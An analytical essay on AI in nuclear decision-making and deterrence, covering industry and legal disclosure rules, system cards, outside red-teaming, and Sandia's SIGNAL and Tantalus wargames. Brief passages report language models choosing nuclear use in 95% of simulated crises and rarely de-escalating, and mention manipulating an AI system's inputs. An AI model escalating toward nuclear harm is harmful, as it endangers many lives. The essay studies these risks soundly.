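Companies have done more to share information with one another than with foreign governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This comes close to what the workshop's participants wanted. But the companies share this information privately, so outsiders cannot tell how often they do it or whether any company has changed a model as a result.

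Legislators have made some reporting compulsory. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. These laws address a question left open at the workshop, why a company would volunteer bad news, by requiring disclosure. But the European law exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and neither law requires anyone to inform a rival state.

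On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which his office described in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It has no text to sign yet, but Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. The United States, China and Russia are all G20 members, so an agreement there could include the governments that matter most for nuclear weapons. Eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A voluntary compact might suit Washington better than regulation.

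### System cards and outside testing

The leading American developers now normally publish system cards, although companies still decide when to do so. In the spring of 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. The California law now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. No comparable public document appears to exist for a military AI system, so the accident investigators and foreign officials whom the workshop had in mind still have none to consult.

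Outside testing has also grown. In late 2024 the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The following summer the two companies tested each other's models and published the results. This was joint red teaming between competitors, without a government in charge, much as the workshop participants had imagined it.

Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees Sandia. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), Anthropic describes a filter the two built, which separated dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Workshop participants had worried that companies could test only with uncontrolled information. For this filter, government specialists supplied the expertise,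 so the company did not need to hold the secrets. The filter may make it harder for someone to get help with a bomb, but China and Russia learn nothing from it about AI in American command posts.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also domestic. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could make system cards more believable if they are allowed to publish their findings and the companies can't replace them at will. The accord might also indirectly help Washington abroad, if officials learn more from it about what American companies have built.

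Tests that include both American and Chinese government evaluators would reduce mistrust more, but they would be much harder to arrange. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, did not include China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hold back even these.

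### How dangerous is AI in nuclear decisions?

Perry World House thinks that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on most other nuclear or AI questions, and has started a project to find some. Concern about AI has already brought governments together, and nuclear diplomats can build on that interest. The centre answers two common objections, that AI changes quickly and that private companies build it. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to military systems that will still be taking shape for years. Because companies build the technology, many standards and tests are already public, and diplomats can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

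The Lima understanding partly supports this view, because China accepted it while refusing to negotiate over its arsenal. But both sides gave up very little. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered letting a machine decide. A promise to keep AI out of some part of early warning would be a better test, since a military might have to give up something it wants. War can also speed up absorption, which the centre relies on being slow. AI Frontiers describes heavy use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks.

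The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to begin with fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of whether its own weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that frontier model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

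A government could begin such a review immediately, without any rival's agreement, and would benefit even if its adversaries did nothing. A secret review improves safety but doesn't build confidence abroad. A state could instead announce that it had held a review and describe the method, much as the workshop suggested for the approval of military AI, without disclosing the faults it found.

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that the fear of a machine launching nuclear weapons is greatly overstated. A King's College London study made headlines in February 2026 because language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of its simulated crises. The essay argues that no leader would put a model in that position, because leaders guard their most important power jealously, there is no data from a nuclear war to train on, and an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs. It also cites a study of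 more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which were for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about the military's priorities, but a military is unlikely to reveal its most secret nuclear work in published requests.

The essay is mainly concerned with how people will act. Leaders who believe that second place in AI means permanent defeat may spend more and feel less secure. Fakes and overconfidence in their own systems may lead them to misjudge an enemy. Much of this is compatible with Williams's argument, since both expect AI to do harm through the humans who rely on it. They disagree more about how much AI is already used in nuclear work. AI Frontiers sees little military demand for it there, while Kimball and Williams say that it is already being integrated. They differ partly because they count different things, since a program that sorts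 satellite images for a warning centre makes no nuclear decision but may influence one.

AI Frontiers recommends regulating hypersonic glide weapons instead, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. It estimates that they could cut a leader's time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This probably overstates the change for long-range weapons, since infrared satellites can still detect their launch rockets, even if their destination stays uncertain for longer. Inspectors could at least count such weapons, but limiting them would require the kind of arms control negotiations that the three leaders in Shenzhen did not announce.

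## Wargame experiments on nuclear, conventional and cyber threats

Arguments about how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis are based on very few real cases. Booth and her colleagues have tried to produce more evidence by recording what people do in wargames. They study threats, including the cyber threats that the 2023 workshop left to other forums.

The example of Purple and Green, from Booth and Reddie's July 2026 article, showed that peace after a threat does not prove the threat worked. Failures of deterrence, such as an invasion, are easy to see, so anyone who counts only visible events will record the failures and miss most of the successes. A government can make the opposite mistake and credit its threats for every year of peace.

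In cyberspace, even the attacks may stay hidden. A defender who finds foreign malware in a power grid often cannot tell whether the intruder wants to spy, prepare for a later war or cut the power tomorrow. Reddie and colleagues point out that public records are also skewed toward crude attacks with widely available tools, because states keep their sophisticated attacks secret.

To tell whether a threat worked, a researcher has to know what the attacker was planning before receiving it. Governments rarely disclose plans they have abandoned, but researchers can record the plans that players abandon in a wargame.

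### Realism, analysis and engagement

Unlike the table-top exercises that the workshop proposed, an experimental wargame is played many times under controlled conditions, and researchers analyse the players' decisions statistically. The 2023 chapter by Booth, Reddie and three others describes the "wargamer's trilemma". A research game should produce data that answer a question, resemble the real world and hold the players' attention, but each aim conflicts with the others.

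Realism can spoil the analysis of a wargame. The team's earlier nuclear game, SIGNAL, used invented countries, but players still treated the large one at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Their moves partly reflected what they already believed about Russia.

Realism can also bore players. A game could require a player who runs a country to choose rations, uniforms and camp layouts for thousands of troops, but few players would still care about the crisis by the end. Bored players may move at random, which makes their data useless.

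Making a wargame more engaging can also make its results harder to analyze. The International Crisis War Game, which other researchers built to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, has a scripted opponent, so every team faces the same adversary and the results are easy to compare. But nothing a team does in the first round changes the second, which gives players less reason to care. A live opponent would hold their interest better, but the games would vary more, so the researchers would have to run many more of them.

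### SIGNAL and smaller nuclear weapons

In *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023), which Booth did not co-write, Reddie and Goldblum used SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a special effect such as a small explosion or a pulse that disables electronics. Supporters think these weapons make a nuclear threat more believable because a leader might really use one, while critics worry about that same possibility.

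SIGNAL has three players, Green, Purple and Orange, who compete online over five rounds to build towns, gather resources and keep their territory. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In each round, players first put tokens on the map and lay cards face down. The colour on the back shows opponents whether a card is nuclear, though the player may be bluffing. Players then decide which of these cards to use. A high-yield weapon destroys six spaces, and a low-yield weapon destroys one.

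In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, and in another 216 they also had tailored ones. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, asking what they would advise a leader to do in similar crises. The percentages below are derived from the regression results in the article.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Game: someone used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
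| Game, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: recommended a nuclear option | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: made a nuclear option the first choice | 9% | 15% |

In the game, tailored weapons made almost no difference. The gap is wider without the last round, in which players could attack without fear of a reply, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In the survey the share roughly doubled, and this difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. (Reddie and Goldblum describe respondents as about three times as likely to recommend nuclear use, which fits the odds better than the percentages.)

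The way the researchers counted may explain part of the survey result. Respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons probably had more nuclear options to choose from. The difference in first choices was not significant. Game players, unlike survey respondents, also had to deal with their opponents' response. If Green fires a small weapon, Purple may answer with a large one.

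People with tailored weapons also seemed to use them in place of bigger ones. In the survey, the share who recommended a high-yield strike fell from 33% to 20%, but in the game the fall was slight and not significant. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that tailored weapons may have mattered little in the game because the two nuclear powers always had matching arsenals.

SIGNAL could not show that deterrence had succeeded, because a player who laid down a nuclear card and never used it might have given way to a threat or might have been bluffing.

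### How Tantalus works

Sandia's team designed its next game, Tantalus, to remove that ambiguity. *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides from early in the three-year project, lists Booth as one of the game's designers. The version in the slides had no nuclear weapons, but the finished game does.

Three people each lead an invented country and try to raise its scores for mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. They can invest at home, spy on the others, or attack with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. According to Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, a game lasts between 12 and 18 rounds. The number is random, so players cannot do what they could in SIGNAL and save an attack for the final round, when nobody can retaliate.

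The designers chose three players because a two-player game is a poor test of threats. If whatever hurts Green helps Purple, Purple would do the damage anyway, so its promise to do it only in retaliation means little. With a third player, Orange, Green and Purple may both lose by fighting each other.

Each round has four phases: planning, threats, revision and execution. In an invented example, Green is just behind Purple in manufacturing. In the planning phase, Green chooses a cyber attack on Purple's factories, while Purple chooses to invest in its mines. In the threat phase, Purple notices how close the scores are and pays to warn Green that it will hit Green's infrastructure with missiles if Green attacks its manufacturing. Because the warning matches Green's planned attack, Green gets a chance to change its plan in the revision phase, and decides to invest in its own factories instead.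 In the execution phase, both countries make their investments.

Purple knows only that no attack came. The researchers can count the threat as a success because they have a record of Green's original plan, the threat and the new plan. If Green had planned to invest from the start, Purple would still have seen no attack, but the researchers would not have credited the threat. If Green had attacked anyway, they would have recorded a failure, and Purple could have retaliated at a lower cost than usual. Whetzel (2023), in *CASTLE*, describes this discount as the advantage of having made a threat.

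A changed plan is good but imperfect evidence of deterrence. Only players who receive a relevant threat get a chance to revise their plans, so some of them might have changed their minds even without the threat. This matters less when researchers compare two kinds of threat, because all threatened players had the same chance to revise. The method also misses players who never plan an attack because they fear retaliation, which is how strategists expect nuclear deterrence to work most of the time.

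The team varied which threats each group could make. In the 2021 design, some players could only threaten a cyber attack in general terms, while others could name the weapon and the target, such as ransomware against the economy. The designers wanted to measure a dilemma described in Booth's 2021 slides, which is whether to reveal a capability when a rival might then defend against it and copy it. Booth and Reddie do not report whether vague or specific threats worked better.

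Tantalus tested threats, not AI systems or CBMs. The 2021 design left out chat so that nobody could make a threat off the record, but this also kept players from reassuring each other. Researchers could adapt the game to test a hotline by letting some groups exchange messages before the revision phase.

### What the players did

Sandia National Laboratories says anyone could join the study online. Booth and Reddie report 394 games and 1,090 players. Each game had three players, which makes 1,182 places in total, so some people probably played more than once.

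The first result is that players changed their plans less often when threatened with cyber rather than nuclear punishment for an attack of any kind. Booth and Reddie infer that players believed the threatener had the cyber weapon but took the harm less seriously. This fits the 2021 design, in which every player had every capability throughout. Real states do doubt each other's cyber weapons, so cyber threats may be even weaker outside the game. The result is not very surprising, though, because the weapons in Tantalus differ in how much damage they do, according to the Nuclear Science & Security Consortium's *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*, a 2022 poster about the project. If the designers made nuclear weapons the most destructive, the rules gave players reason to fear them most.

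The second result was that players planning a cyber attack were just as likely to back down as those planning a conventional one. This is more interesting than the first result because many strategists doubt that threats can deter cyber attacks. But Letchford and colleagues had aimed for rough parity between cyber and conventional options, so that neither would be the obvious choice. This makes the comparison fairer but the game less realistic, because real cyber attacks are often cheaper than missile strikes and harder to trace. The poster describes one attempt to include this difference by hiding for several rounds who had carried out certain attacks.

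Players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyber attack, although threats worked about equally well against both kinds of attack. Booth and Reddie think players had resigned themselves to cyber attacks, and conclude that states are failing to use a tool that works. They compare this resignation with the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, but the passage they quote is about how little cyber capabilities deter on their own, which is closer to their first result.

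Other explanations are possible. Threats used up resources, so players may have saved them for more harmful attacks. Players may also have threatened cyber attackers only when they expected the threat to work. If so, the success rate would fall if players or governments made such threats routinely.

The article gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether nuclear threats worked slightly more often than cyber threats or several times as often. It also does not describe recruitment or the statistical tests. These omissions matter most for the claim that cyber and conventional attackers were equally likely to back down. The two rates may have been nearly identical, or the difference may have been too uncertain to support a conclusion, like the difference between 61% and 66% in SIGNAL. Whetzel, who led the online game's design, said in 2023 that he looked forward to sharing results the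 next year.

### Online players and national leaders

Booth and Reddie accept that there are doubts about the external validity of online wargames, meaning the extent to which their results hold in the real world. Players risk only losing a game, whereas a president who ignores a nuclear threat risks whole cities and usually consults generals and allies first. Booth and Reddie reply that their scenarios reflect the complexity of real policy, that computer models and simulations leave out human decision-making, and that the alternative is, to some extent, "no data at all".

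Simulations can now include players that reason in words, but these are not human either. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the opponents in simulated nuclear crises and de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. This figure does not show how people would have responded, and it is not comparable with the results from Tantalus, which measured changes of plan after a threat.

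SIGNAL players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of games, while no state has used one in war since 1945, so the frequencies in these games are poor forecasts. Comparisons between types of threat may be more reliable. If players take nuclear threats more seriously than cyber threats, leaders may too, even if they are much more cautious overall, but the games alone cannot prove this.

Reddie and Goldblum found that overall nuclear use was nearly the same in games with more and fewer players who had worked in national security. However, each additional player with that background raised the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon by about 40%. Most people with security jobs have never had to make a decision like a president's.

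Researchers can also question officials directly. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion*, ran a survey experiment inside US Cyber Command and found little evidence that technical differences between weapons had systematic effects. Jost suggests that officials' views may depend on the organisation they work for, an influence missing when someone plays alone at home. Although this evidence comes from real officials, researchers cannot use a survey to observe anyone calling off an attack against a live opponent.

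### Comparison with the 2020 Sandia report

In *Why does cyber deterrence fail, and when might it succeed?* (2020), Uribe, Bonin and nine co-authors, including Booth, had already approached the subject without an experiment. They proposed a framework for judging deterrent options and applied it to one hypothetical scenario, in which a country called Red plants malware and then uses it to cause a power cut.

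Both works support continued government efforts to deter cyber attacks. Uribe and colleagues argue that perfect defence is impossible because a defender must guard every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. Their definition of deterrence also includes denial through good defences, whereas Tantalus measured only threats of punishment.

The 2020 paper is more cautious about when deterrence works. It examines which attackers a government can deter, and in which circumstances, whereas Booth and Reddie report overall results. Its scenario also separates installing malware from setting it off, so a threat might prevent the power cut even if it had failed to keep Red out of the grid. In Tantalus, by contrast, a player plans an attack as a single action.

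Uribe and colleagues also criticise sorting cyber incidents by whether they amount to a "use of force", which could justify a military response under international law. States often use cyber operations because they can gain an advantage while staying below that level. A threat to answer such an operation with missiles may be hard to believe. Tantalus players do not have to justify retaliation to courts, voters or allies, and under the game's rules it takes fewer resources after a threat. This may be one reason threats to deter cyber attacks looked more promising in the game than they do in the 2020 report.

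The Tantalus results also suggest that a government need not answer a cyber attack with another cyber attack. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that cyber deterrence should be part of a strategy across all domains. But Booth warned in her 2021 slides that deterrence across domains may escalate a conflict. If a government threatens nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack and the attack comes anyway, the government must either start a nuclear war or show that it was bluffing.
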